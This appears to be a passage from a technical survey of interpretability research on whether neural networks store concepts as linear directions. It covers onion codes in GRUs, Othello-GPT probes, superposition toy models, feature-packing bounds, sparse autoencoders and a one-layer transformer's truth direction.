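To find out what the trained GRUs had learned, the researchers edited the final state and checked whether the network then repeated the edited sequence. One kind of edit looked for a separate subspace for each position and replaced its contents. Another looked for a subspace for each pair of neighbouring symbols. The onion edit added the difference between learned vectors for the new symbol and the old one, scaled according to position. The researchers also trained linear probes to predict the whole sequence from the final state:

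| Size of state | Edit by position | Edit by pair | Onion edit | Linear probe | Linear probe, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% | 1% | 31% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% | 1% | 89% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% | 31% | 98% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% | 89% | 100% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% | 97% | 100% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% | 99% | 100% |

The GRUs solved the task at every size, with 95 per cent of sequences correct at size 48, 97 per cent at size 64 and all of them at size 128 and above. In the networks of size 64, the gates closed gradually and together, so each new symbol entered the state at a smaller scale. At size 1,024, the gates for different coordinates closed abruptly at different times, which gave each position its own part of the state. The onion edit also worked at size 1,024, perhaps because the gates still closed in order, so its success alone does not prove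 that a network uses an onion code. The evidence is stronger for the small networks because the linear methods failed on them.

Storing 30 symbols at nine positions along separate directions requires 270 directions, far more than 64 dimensions can hold at right angles. An onion code needs only 30 directions, used at different scales. (Superposition is another response to the same shortage.)

### Whether the onion refutes the argument

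The onion code has some linear structure. In the miniature version, changing the second symbol from − to + raises the state by 0.8 whatever the first symbol is, so the parallelism is 1. The onion edit likewise adds the same vector whenever it makes a given replacement at a given position, regardless of the other symbols. Its success suggests that even the smallest GRUs have fairly consistent difference vectors but lack linear decodability. Csordás and colleagues place the code outside the linear representation hypothesis because no position has its own subspace. Lee and colleagues count it as a counterexample only to the strong form of the hypothesis.

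The last column of the table, which matters most for the argument about readers, describes GRUs that received blank inputs instead of their own previous outputs while repeating. At size 64, removing this feedback raised the linear probe's accuracy from 1 to 89 per cent, and the network still solved the task perfectly. Only the reader changed, while the size and task stayed the same. The division experiment lacks this kind of comparison. New decoders trained without feedback to read the onion states recovered only 25 per cent of the sequences at this size.

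However, a GRU without feedback is still a non-linear reader, and its states also became linearly decodable. So the representation depends on which codes the reader can decode, and a linear code does not require a strictly linear reader. Network size also matters, since the largest networks had feedback and could have used an onion code but gave each position its own subspace. This fits the view of Elhage and colleagues that non-linear packing is worth its drawbacks only when space is short.

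Even the small GRUs make each symbol linearly readable when they output it. Their output layer is a matrix followed by a softmax, and each symbol dominates the state by the time the layer has to produce it. The argument from linear readers therefore applies to a concept's format when a linear reader uses it, but a network can store the concept differently until then.

It is unknown how often large language models do this. Csordás and colleagues suspect that similar codes could arise in transformers, which must fit an enormous number of features into a relatively small residual stream, but they did not test this. An onion code is suited to recalling items in a fixed order. In a transformer, many heads and neurons in the same layer may need different concepts at once, so none of them can rely on another to decode and remove an item first.

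## The Othello board and the middle layers

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer on the board game Othello. They could recover the state of the board from its activations with a non-linear probe, but much less well with a linear one, so the transformer seemed to have learned a non-linear code. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, labelled the board state differently and recovered it almost perfectly with a linear probe.

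### A network that never sees the board

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if the new disc and another disc of the same colour enclose a straight line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. A disc can change colour many times in a game, so working out the board from a list of moves takes some computation.

Li and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer, which they named Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its input was the list of squares played so far, and its only task was to predict the next move. Each of the 60 squares that start empty had its own token. The network's top choice was legal 99.99 per cent of the time, compared with about 7 per cent before training. In another run, they chose one of the four possible opening moves and left out every game that began with it,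 about a quarter of all games. The error rate on games with that opening was only 0.02 per cent, so the network had not simply memorised games.

The researchers trained probes on each layer's activations to classify every square as black, white or empty. The linear probe multiplied the activation by a matrix and applied a softmax. The non-linear probe added a hidden layer of ReLU neurons. The linear probe was wrong at least 20 per cent of the time in every layer, while the non-linear probe reached an error of 1.7 per cent.

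Nanda and colleagues kept the linear probe and the trained network but changed the labels. A disc was now "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. Accuracy in per cent was as follows:

| Probe | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 4 | Layer 6 | Layer 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, black/white/empty | 74.8 | 74.9 | 75.0 | 74.8 | 74.4 |
| Non-linear, black/white/empty | 88.6 | 93.3 | 97.5 | 98.7 | 98.3 |
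| Linear, mine/yours/empty | 94.8 | 97.2 | 99.0 | 99.6 | 99.5 |

### Why the labels change the verdict

For an occupied square, let *m* be 1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move ("mine") and −1 if it belongs to the opponent ("yours"), and let *p* be 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The disc is black when *mp* is 1 and white when *mp* is −1. If a network stores *m* and *p* along separate directions, the black discs are at (*m*, *p*) = (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the white discs are at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Colour is then the XOR of the two stored features, so a linear probe for colour fails, though a non-linear probe can succeed. Likewise, if a network stored colour and turn along separate directions, "mine or yours" would be an XOR.

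Anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert "black or white" into "mine or yours" and back, so the two descriptions contain the same information, but "mine or yours" is easier to use. Suppose a neuron has to detect that a move is legal because the square is empty, the next square along is yours and the one after that is mine. With a weight of 1 on each of these three facts and a threshold of 2.5, it responds only when all three hold, whichever player is moving. In terms of black and white, the two discs would have to be white then black on black's turn, and black then white on white's turn. A network could use two neurons for this, each with the turn as an extra input. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) gives the same basic reason for preferring "mine or yours", which is that the rules for a legal move depend only on which discs are the player's own. Some of the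 attention heads that Nanda and colleagues examined took information only from every other move, which separates one player's moves from the other's.

Relabelling a concept after a probe has failed could make the linear representation hypothesis impossible to refute. Nanda and colleagues recognise that whether a representation is linear can be a matter of perspective. If a network that computes gravity stores the square of a distance, we could call that a non-linear representation of distance or a linear representation of its square. In Othello, however, we can check whether the network uses the new labels.

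To do so, they added the probe's "mine" vector for one square to the activations at every layer, then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Across 1,000 test positions, the predictions averaged 2.72 errors per position without the intervention and 0.10 with it. Li and colleagues' method, which adjusted the activations by gradient descent until the non-linear probe's output matched the altered board, left 0.12 errors. Adding the "empty" vector to erase a disc reduced the errors from 2.73 to 0.02. The same vector for a square worked in many different positions, which an accurate probe would not guarantee.

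### What untrained networks already contain

If a probe can find a direction in a network with random weights, training is not needed to explain that direction. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) says that information emerges from training only if there is a gap between the trained network and an untrained one of the same design.

When probes classify squares using the labels black, white and empty, training reduces the error of a linear probe slightly and that of a non-linear probe greatly. Li and colleagues' linear probe had an error of 27 to 29 per cent on a network with random weights and 20 to 23 per cent on the trained one. Their non-linear probe had an error of about 26 per cent on random weights and as low as 1.7 per cent after training. Nanda and colleagues report that a linear probe on random weights was right only 34 to 37 per cent of the time, compared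 with 71 to 73 per cent for Li and colleagues. The lower figure is probably too low to be a fair baseline, because always answering "empty" was right 53 per cent of the time in Li and colleagues' data.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, compared linear probes on Othello-GPT with a baseline that uses no network activations. The baseline's simple classifiers received a record of which player had placed each disc, but did not work out the flips. They classified squares as black, white or empty with 80 per cent accuracy, compared with 74 per cent for a linear probe. With the labels "mine" and "yours", the baseline reached 81 per cent and the linear probe 99 per cent. The probe's success with these labels therefore shows that the network has worked out the flips and stored the result linearly.

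Language models are harder to assess, because a network with random weights already contains many directions. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the Pythia language models and on copies with random weights. A language model described each feature, then tried to identify the text where the feature was active from that description. In the larger models, its scores were similar for trained and random weights. The scores were close to chance when every occurrence of a token received a new random embedding.

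One possible reason is that a random matrix preserves sums of directions. If an activation is *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂, multiplying it by *W* gives *z*₁*Wd*₁ + *z*₂*Wd*₂, so each feature still has its own direction and the same strength. Each token starts with its own embedding, even in an untrained network, and later layers can pass on that direction without any training. Heap and colleagues found that features in the randomised models mostly responded to one or a few tokens at every depth, while features in the later layers of trained models responded to a wider range of tokens. Training may therefore not be needed to explain a direction that marks a particular word, but it is still needed to explain a direction for something that many different words can express.

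### Where the board is clearest

Linear probes can read different concepts at different depths in Othello-GPT. Whether a square is empty depends only on whether its token appears in the list of moves, and a probe could distinguish empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9 per cent accuracy immediately after the first layer's attention heads. Who owns a square also depends on which discs have been flipped, and probe accuracy for ownership reached 99 per cent only at layer 4.

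Legal moves became easier to read from the activations through the last layer. Nanda and colleagues applied the unembedding to the activations at each layer, as if that layer were the last. The top prediction was illegal 21.5 per cent of the time after the first layer, 4.9 per cent after the fifth and 0.1 per cent after the eighth. But the error of Li and colleagues' non-linear probe for the board rose from 1.7 to 4.6 per cent over the last layer.

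The softmax argument can explain why Othello-GPT would linearly represent which moves are legal, but not why it would linearly represent who owns each square. Othello-GPT was trained on games in which each move was picked at random from the legal ones, so the correct log-odds are 0 between two legal moves, whoever owns the discs, and infinite between a legal and an illegal move. The final layer therefore has to separate legal from illegal moves, but the softmax does not require a direction for the owner of each square.

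The argument from linear readers explains the middle layers better. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes the first five layers as computing the state of the board and the next two as using it to find legal moves. Simple rules about the contents of squares explained more than 70 per cent of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 MLP neurons in the sixth layer. Because these neurons begin with a weighted sum of their inputs, this result implies that the representation of the board is close to linear by the time it reaches them.

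Singh and colleagues also switched off the neurons that their rules linked to a particular pattern of discs. For squares outside the central 4 × 4 block, this cut a move's probability to below 1 per cent of its original value in 7.7 per cent of positions where that pattern made the move legal, compared with 0.8 per cent where a different pattern did. The effect was specific to the pattern, but in most positions the network could still predict the move in some other way.

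Further evidence suggests that the network does not rely on its representation of the board alone. From about the middle of the game, the network sometimes got all the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the full board, and this became more common towards the end. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler rules may be enough when few squares are empty. Even in this half of the game, using a vector to change the represented board changed the predicted moves as expected.

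### A peak in the middle of language models

In language models, the clearest linear structure is often further from the output. Lee and colleagues' survey describes this as a gap between theory and experiment, since the softmax theorems cover only the last layer. Its examples include the following:

- **Sentiment and toxicity:** linear probing and steering, which adds a vector to change the output, worked best in the middle layers and less well towards the end.
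- **Time and place:** the accuracy of linear probes levelled off about halfway through the network.
- **Political perspective:** probes and interventions were most effective in the middle layers.
- **Refusal, sycophancy, truthfulness and three other behaviours:** both methods worked best at the 15th layer of a 28-layer model.

Lee and colleagues also note that the non-linear representations in their survey came most often from the last layer. They count Othello-GPT as further evidence that linear representations are found in the middle layers, but probes trained on Othello-GPT are most accurate near the end of the network.

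Probing and steering may work well in the middle layers for different reasons. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) removed parts of a model that contributed to a probe's score but not to the output. The score collapsed while the output rarely changed, so the layer with the best probe may not be the one where the model uses the concept. Steering may work better in the middle partly because a vector added there has more layers left to act through than one added later. In Othello-GPT, too, the interventions worked only when they covered enough layers.

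### Compression in the middle layers

Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, offer an explanation for a related pattern. They used the activations from each layer of several language models as inputs for 32 tasks, such as classifying and clustering texts. The best layer was usually near the middle and beat the last one by 2 to 16 per cent on average.

Skean and colleagues measured how widely the activations for a prompt spread across different directions. If *p*ᵢ is the share of the total size that lies along the *i*th principal direction, the measure is the entropy −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ. It is 0 if all the activations lie along one direction and log 4, or 1.39, if they spread equally over four. In Pythia, which predicts the next token, the entropy fell sharply in the middle layers. They argue that these layers discard irrelevant detail but keep what is useful for many tasks,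 while the last layers specialise in predicting the next token.

Results from image models gave some support for the role of the training objective. In four transformers that do not predict an image piece by piece, accuracy increased through the last layer. In AIM, which predicts the next patch of an image, entropy fell and accuracy peaked in the middle layers. The models also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the objective.

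Compression also cannot be the whole explanation, because middle layers outperform the last one even in BERT, which predicts missing words from both sides and showed little compression. In any case, low entropy does not imply linear representations, so the gap that Lee and colleagues describe remains. Activations can lie in a plane and still form a circle or an XOR.

### What each explanation predicts about depth

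The five explanations lead us to expect different patterns across layers:

| Explanation | Where directions should be clearest | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics of text | In the embeddings, for concepts tied to single words | Gemma's months match the predicted circle, but "May" moves into place only in later layers |
| Softmax | In the last layer, for concepts that set the odds of the next token | Legality in Othello-GPT fits; sentiment and political perspective do not |
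| Gradient descent in a deep linear network | At one end, with a steady change from inputs to targets | Small image networks fit; a peak in the middle does not |
| Linear readers | Wherever later layers read the concept | Ownership in Othello-GPT fits, but nobody has moved the reader |
| Superposition | At no particular depth, unless the number of features varies between layers | No clear test |

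Of these, only the argument from linear readers readily explains a peak in the middle. Early layers may not yet have computed a concept, and later layers don't need to preserve it once the last reader has used it. Non-linear steps tend to reduce parallelism, and after the last reader that loss could go uncorrected. But each transformer layer adds to the residual stream, so an old direction can also survive to the end unless a later layer cancels or obscures it. Unless we know which layers read a concept, we can fit this account to almost any peak after the fact.

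One-layer models may be a problem for this explanation. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* reports that a linear probe for "mine or yours" works even in a one-layer Othello-GPT, where only the unembedding reads the layer's output. Some of the probe's success may come from information about who placed each disc, which gave 81 per cent accuracy in Garg's baseline. A stronger test would be to train Othello networks of equal depth with the output attached to different layers, then check whether the depth at which the ownership directions are clearest also changes.

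## Packing many features into few dimensions

A space of *d* dimensions has only *d* directions at right angles to one another, and a language model may need directions for far more features than that. Activations have only thousands of dimensions, but researchers at Anthropic found about twelve million interpretable features in Claude 3 Sonnet, as Adler and Shavit note in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024). Superposition would fit in the extra features by letting the directions overlap slightly, which would introduce small errors. Elhage and colleagues built a toy model to find out when training produces this arrangement.

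### Five features in two dimensions

The input is a list *x* of *n* features. Each feature is 0 with probability *S*, the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into a shorter vector *h* = *Wx* with *d* entries, then reconstructs the list:

*x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*Wx* + *b*).

The *i*th column of *W*, written *W*ᵢ, is the direction of feature *i*, and the network uses the same vector to read the feature back. Training reduces the squared error of the reconstruction, with more weight on more important features.

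Elhage and colleagues trained this network on five features of differing importance with *d* = 2. When the features were always present, the network represented the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. At 80 per cent sparsity, the four most important features formed two pairs, and the two features in each pair pointed in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, all five features pointed to the corners of a pentagon.

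Two terms in the loss explain the change. For inputs with one active feature of value 1, the loss summed over the features is

Σᵢ *I*ᵢ (1 − ReLU(‖*W*ᵢ‖² + *b*ᵢ))² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ *I*ⱼ ReLU(*W*ⱼ·*W*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ)²,

where *I* is a feature's importance. The first term, the feature benefit, shrinks as the network represents more features. The second, interference, grows when directions overlap. Without the ReLU, any overlap adds to the loss. With it, a negative overlap costs nothing, because the ReLU turns the false reading into 0. For five equally important features, with directions of length 1 and no bias, the totals are:

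| Arrangement | Features dropped | Loss without ReLU | Loss with ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two perpendicular directions | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Two opposite pairs | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Pentagon | 0 | 7.5 | 0.95 |

Neighbours in the pentagon have a cosine similarity of 0.31, so each active feature causes two false readings of 0.31. If we lengthen the directions to a squared length of 1.45 and set the bias to −0.45, the false readings disappear and a feature of 1 still reads as 1. But the bias also makes weaker features read too low, so a feature of 0.5 reads as 0.28.

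The table leaves out inputs with several active features. If both members of an opposite pair have the value 1, they cancel and the network recovers neither. With five features, the share of non-empty inputs that contain at least two features is 39 per cent at a sparsity of 80 per cent, 20 per cent at 90 and 2 per cent at 99. As sparsity rises, the best arrangement therefore depends increasingly on inputs with one active feature.

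*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the smallest case, in which two yes-or-no features are stored in one number, *h* = *x*₁ − *x*₂. If each feature is present with probability *p*, dropping one gives an expected squared error of *p*, while storing both gives 2*p*². At *p* = 0.1, these errors are 0.1 and 0.02. A linear regression on *h* explains only half of the variation in either feature, however sparse they are, because the other feature contributes equally to *h*. A linear probe with a threshold of 0.5 does much better, because it misses the first feature only when both are present.

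With 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the trained networks often arranged features in opposite pairs, along with triangles, tetrahedra and pentagons. Elhage and colleagues suspect that these neat shapes are partly specific to the toy model. In support, Shi and colleagues cite work by Scherlis and colleagues in which a different loss favoured one large block of overlapping features over many small shapes.

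### Nearly perpendicular directions

Five directions in a plane overlap heavily, but in a space of many dimensions the overlaps can be tiny. If two vectors each have *d* entries, chosen at random to be 1/√*d* or −1/√*d*, their inner product is a sum of *d* terms, each 1/*d* or −1/*d*. Most of these terms cancel, so the sum is typically about 1/√*d* in size. In 4,096 dimensions, that is 1/64, or about 0.016.

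*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* uses this to calculate how many nearly orthogonal directions fit. The probability that two of these vectors have a cosine similarity above μ in absolute value is at most 2 exp(−*d*μ²/2). Summing this over all pairs shows that we can find about exp(*d*μ²/4) vectors with no pair above μ. For μ = 0.1, the formula guarantees about 28,000 directions in 4,096 dimensions and about 780 million in 8,192. The number grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so doubling the dimensions squares it.

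The overlaps still add up when many features are active. Suppose we read one feature in 4,096 dimensions while 50 others are active, each with strength 1. Each adds an error of about 1/64 with a random sign, so the total error is typically √50/64, or 0.11. An absent feature then reads as 0 ± 0.11 and a present one as 1 ± 0.11. A threshold of 0.5 is 4.5 standard deviations from both, so only about three absent features in a million exceed it. With 400 active features, the typical error is 0.31 and more than 5 per cent of absent features exceed the threshold.

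### What the toy model assumes

In the toy model, the equation *h* = *Wx* gives each feature a direction before training begins. A feature adds the same vector to *h* whatever the values of the other features, so its parallelism is always 1. Training can only change the directions and lengths of these vectors. The toy model therefore counters the objection that there would not be enough room for linear representations, but it does not show what causes them.

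The reply is that linearly stored features take less computation to read than nonlinearly stored ones when the later layers read linearly. Overlap between directions adds little computation, because a neuron's bias and ReLU can filter out small interference. This reply combines superposition with the argument from linear readers, so it is only as strong as that argument.

Packing features this way also requires that they be sparse and that there be enough dimensions. In the 64-dimensional GRUs that learned an onion code, nine of 270 possible combinations of symbol and position were present at once. If each combination had a random direction, the other eight would have added noise of about 0.35 (√8/8) to the reading of any one, causing frequent errors. That may be why training produced a non-linear code in these GRUs.

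### Storing features that a weighted sum can read

When features are read linearly, the interference between them depends mainly on how many are active at once. If *k* features are active, each with a strength of at most 1, and no two directions have a cosine similarity above μ, the interference cannot exceed *k*μ. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* uses this bound to prove that a number of dimensions proportional to *k*² log *n* is enough to read all *n* features by weighted sums, within a fixed error, whichever *k* features are active.

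The paper also proves that no arrangement does much better. Linear reading requires a number of dimensions at least proportional to (*k*²/log *k*) log(*n*/*k*). A non-linear method that searches for the list of features with the smallest total strength that reproduces the activation needs only about *k* log(*n*/*k*). Doubling the number of active features therefore roughly doubles the dimensions needed for the non-linear method, but roughly quadruples them for linear reading. For yes-or-no features, adding a bias and a ReLU to the weighted sum does not lower the requirement, because a threshold on the weighted sum already separates "yes" from "no" for any feature that the ReLU can.

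These bounds cover the worst combination of features, in which all the interference has the same sign. For a million features with 50 active at once, the random construction needs about 550,000 dimensions to guarantee an error below 0.5 in every reading. By the earlier noise estimate, 4,096 dimensions would give about three false readings per input on average. Training reduces an average loss, so the average-case estimate is probably closer to what matters for a language model, provided that features that occur together do not interfere in the same direction.

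The same paper shows that the stored directions need not be nearly perpendicular. Suppose a network stores "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (1, 1), two directions with a cosine similarity of 0.71. Reading "cat" with (1, −1) and "happy" with (0, 1) recovers both features exactly. Each reading vector only has to be nearly perpendicular to the directions of the other features. If we also require the storing and reading vectors to have lengths close to 1, the stored directions must be nearly perpendicular.

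### Computing with overlapping features

A network also has to compute new features from the ones it stores. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues studied a layer that computes the AND of every pair of *m* yes-or-no features in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024). One neuron can compute a single AND as ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1), so using one neuron per pair would take 499,500 neurons for 1,000 features. In their more efficient design, each neuron adds up a random subset of the features and subtracts 1, so it responds when at least two are present. Averaging the neurons whose subsets contain both members of a pair gives the AND of that pair, with little interference if few features are active. The number of neurons grows only as about *m*^(2/3), apart from logarithmic factors, even when the inputs are in superposition.

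They also proved that a weighted sum of the outputs of a wide enough layer with random weights can already approximate any of these ANDs. A linear probe could therefore find a direction for "royal and male" that training did not create, which is another reason to compare probe results with those from an untrained network. Linear decodability may also be too weak for further computation. If a threshold separates the presence of each of two features from its absence by only a tiny margin, there may be no MLP layer that makes their AND linearly separable.

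Adler and Shavit found a limit on how many features a layer can compute by counting the tasks its parameters could be set to perform. Suppose a network's parameters can be set to output 1,000 features in any order. There are 1,000! orders, and each needs its own setting, so the parameters must hold at least 8,530 bits. In general, a network that can be set to compute any list of *F* ANDs needs on the order of *F* log *F* bits. A layer of width *d* has about *d*² parameters, so if each parameter holds a fixed number of bits, the layer can compute at most on the order of *d*²/log *d* features. For *d* = 4,096 this is roughly 1.4 million, up to an unknown constant.

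Hänni and colleagues' design does not violate this limit, because it always computes the same set of ANDs. Adler and Shavit's construction comes close to the limit, and they report later work that found one of its techniques in small networks trained by gradient descent. If the limit describes real layers, a network can store exponentially many directions but cannot compute enough features to use them all. Both papers study growth rates for yes-or-no features, so neither gives a reliable count for a language model.

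### A theory of atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, take sparse linear storage as a postulate and derive predictions from it. They assume that the activation for a text *x* is

*f*(*x*) = *A* *z*(*x*),

where the columns of *A* are directions of length 1 and *z*(*x*) lists the strengths of the features, none of them negative and at most *K* of them above zero. They call *A* and *z* together a sparse dictionary. It must also satisfy ‖*Av*‖ ≥ γ‖*v*‖ for some fixed γ > 0 and every list *v* with at most 2*K* non-zero entries.

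This last condition ensures that two different lists of features, each with at most *K* non-zero entries, never produce the same activation. Their difference has at most 2*K* non-zero entries, so the condition prevents *A* from mapping it to zero. Shi and colleagues give an example that the condition rules out, three directions in a plane at 120 degrees to one another. Those directions add up to zero, so no decoder can distinguish all three features at full strength from no features at all.

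If texts use every combination of *K* features, with enough variety in the features' strengths, the dictionary is essentially unique. No other dictionary can describe all the activations exactly with fewer features per text, and a dictionary with fewer directions must use at least 2*K* features for some texts. Peng and colleagues call the features of this dictionary atomic. They also prove that a sparse autoencoder too small to hold all the atomic features should still recover the most common ones if it activates the right number of features per text.

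This "recovery principle" makes a testable prediction, because many researchers believe that the features of sparse autoencoders are unstable and split into finer ones as the autoencoder grows. Peng and colleagues trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 features on two models that turn a text into a single vector. They counted two directions as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7:

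- **Different sizes:** about 70 per cent of the directions in the autoencoders with 4,096 features had a match in every larger one.
- **Different data:** between 26 and 59 per cent of directions matched across pairs of training sets, compared with at most 15 per cent for principal components.
- **Broad and narrow features:** autoencoders with 65,536 or 131,072 features were best on average at recovering both, such as words beginning with "a" and words beginning with "ab".

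For words beginning with "a", the broad feature was harder to find in medium-sized autoencoders than in the smallest or largest ones, as the theory predicts. This difference disappeared when the smaller autoencoders could use as many features per text as the largest, so it probably came from limiting that number too strictly.

Agreement across training sets is the strongest of these results, because an autoencoder that only fitted its own data would be unlikely to find the same directions in other data. But every autoencoder in the tests rewrites vectors as sparse sums of directions, so the tests support the postulate more strongly against arbitrary directions than against non-linear codes. Heap and colleagues found that autoencoders can score well on models with random weights, so repeating the tests on an untrained model would show how much of the agreement comes from training. The tests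 used text-embedding models, and Peng and colleagues suggest testing the residual stream next.

### What random vectors already show

Random high-dimensional vectors are nearly perpendicular, so finding nearly perpendicular directions in a trained model does not confirm superposition. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* tested such findings by repeating an experiment by Park and colleagues on the language model Gemma-2B. The original experiment had found perpendicular directions in hierarchies of concepts, such as animals and mammals. Much the same pattern appeared for joy and sadness, which we might expect to point in opposite directions, and for categories filled with unrelated objects. It also appeared when random unembeddings replaced the model's own.

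Gemma-2B has 2,048 dimensions, so two random directions are usually nearly perpendicular, and their cosine similarity has a standard deviation of only 0.022. The experiment also used whitening, a linear transformation that makes the unembeddings vary equally in every direction. If there are no more tokens than dimensions, whitening can make all the tokens exactly perpendicular. For example, it can do this for the letters "a" to "f" in six dimensions. If an invented category contains "a", "b" and "c", the sum of their vectors is then perpendicular to "a" minus "b", whatever the letters mean. Real vocabularies have many more tokens than there are dimensions, so these relations hold only approximately, but they also hold approximately for random vectors.

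The average overlap is a poor measure of how well training has packed the directions, because even a perfect packing would have nearly the same average as random directions. Shi and colleagues give a lower limit of *n*(*n* − *d*)/*d* on the total squared overlap of *n* directions of length 1 in *d* dimensions. For a million directions in 4,096 dimensions, this means the typical overlap is at least 0.01559, which is only about 0.2 per cent below the 0.01563 for random directions.

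A better test is to check which features overlap. In Elhage and colleagues' toy models, features that always occurred together had perpendicular directions if there were enough dimensions, and features that never occurred together had opposite directions. Random directions would show neither pattern. The result for joy and sadness is inconclusive because whitening pushes directions towards right angles.

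The objection does not apply to parallelism. Random difference vectors for two word pairs would have a cosine similarity of about 0, so a value of 0.5 in 2,048 dimensions is more than 20 standard deviations above chance.

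## A direction for truth in a one-layer transformer

Some properties that language models represent as directions, such as whether a statement is true, are not expressed by any single word. *The Geometry of Truth*, by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, reports that activations for true and false statements separate linearly in large language models. Ordinary text does not label its statements as true or false, so it is unclear why next-token prediction would produce such a direction. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, which they work out in a one-layer transformer.

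### True statements near other true ones

The starting point is the "truth co-occurrence hypothesis", the idea that true statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. For example, a text that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to also claim that the Earth is flat. The hypothesis builds on *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023), which proposes that models group speakers with common features into personas and use these to distinguish true statements from false ones. The newer hypothesis does not require truthful and untruthful speakers to use different words.

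As evidence, Ravfogel and colleagues analysed MAVEN-FACT (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2024), a dataset that labels events mentioned in articles according to whether they happened. Of the 71,274 events labelled "certain-true" or "certain-false", 2.09 per cent were certain-false. If these were scattered independently, two events from the same article would both be certain-false with probability 0.0209², or 0.00044. The actual figure was 0.0009, about twice as high. So if one event in an article is certain-false, the chance that another is too rises from about 2 to about 4 per cent.

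This is weak support for the hypothesis, because the annotators judged each event from the article alone. "Certain-false" marks an event that the article presents as not having happened. A sentence such as "the talks never took place" contains a certain-false event even if the sentence is true. The counts show that denied events cluster, but not whether false statements do.

### What a model gains by tracking truth

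To study the hypothesis in isolation, Ravfogel and colleagues generated sequences of four tokens: a subject, an attribute, another subject and another attribute. Each subject has one correct attribute. Each sequence has a hidden truth bit, which is true with probability ρ. If it is true, both attributes are correct, as in "France Paris Japan Tokyo". Otherwise, the generator picks both at random from all *A* attributes, as in "France Lima Japan Oslo". The only clue to the truth bit is whether the first attribute matches its subject.

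Suppose that *A* is large and the model has memorised every fact. If it ignores the truth bit, its best prediction after "Japan" is to give "Tokyo" a probability of ρ and spread the rest evenly. Its loss is then −log ρ on a true sequence and log *A* − log(1 − ρ) on a false one. If it tracks the bit, these losses fall to 0 and log *A*. The average saving is

*H*(ρ) = −ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ),

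which is the binary entropy of ρ. It is largest at ρ = 0.5, where it equals 0.69. At ρ = 0.99 it is only 0.056, and more than four fifths of that comes from the 1 per cent of sequences that are false.

The saving is a reason to compute the truth bit, but it doesn't explain why the model stores the bit as a direction, because a non-linear code would give the same saving.

### Cancellation and normalisation

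In the simplest version of the network, the attention layer takes an equal-weighted average over the tokens so far and adds it to the current token's vector. A normalisation step then divides the result by its length. The network has no MLP. Each token has one coordinate for its embedding and another for its unembedding, and each position in the sequence has its own marker coordinate. Training changes only the matrix that determines what each token contributes to the average.

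After training, a subject adds its correct attribute to the output coordinates and subtracts itself from the input coordinates. An attribute subtracts itself from the output coordinates and adds its subject to the input coordinates. "France" contributes +Paris and −France, while "Paris" contributes −Paris and +France, so the two cancel. "Lima" contributes −Lima and +Peru, which do not cancel the contributions from "France".

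We can follow this in a small example with 20 subjects and 20 attributes. Let every contribution have strength 3, so that it is 1 after averaging over three tokens, and leave out what the positions contribute to the average. At "Japan", the vector then looks like this:

| | "France Paris Japan" | "France Lima Japan" |
|---|---|---|
| Left over from the first two tokens | nothing | +Paris, −France, −Lima, +Peru |
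| Also present | +Tokyo, position marker | +Tokyo, position marker |
| Length | √2 = 1.41 | √6 = 2.45 |
| Position marker after division by length | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| Probability of "Tokyo" | 94% | 35% |

(The probabilities use the scaling from the experiments, which multiplies the normalised vector by the square root of its 83 dimensions.)

Before normalisation, the position marker is 1 whether the statement is true or false. Normalisation divides it by the vector's length, which differs between true and false statements, so a linear probe can recover the truth bit from this coordinate with a threshold of 0.55.

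The same division makes the prediction less confident after a false statement, because a longer vector leads to smaller logits. "Paris" also ends up with the same logit as "Tokyo". Ravfogel and colleagues prove that this tie occurs after any false statement in networks with this structure. The circuit is therefore imperfect, since the ideal prediction after a false statement would give "Tokyo" a probability of only 5 per cent.

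In this network, the difference in length changes the prediction directly. The unembedding does not read the position marker, and the direction that a probe finds along the marker is a by-product. In the linear-reader argument, by contrast, a concept gets a direction because later layers need to read it.

### Why normalisation is necessary here

Ravfogel and colleagues prove that without normalisation, no linear separator exists at the first attribute. The proof compares two true statements, "France Paris" and "Peru Lima", with two false ones, "France Lima" and "Peru Paris". Before normalisation, each activation is the sum of a part that depends on the subject and a part that depends on the attribute. The two true activations therefore add up to the same vector as the two false ones, so no linear probe can separate the two pairs, as with XOR.

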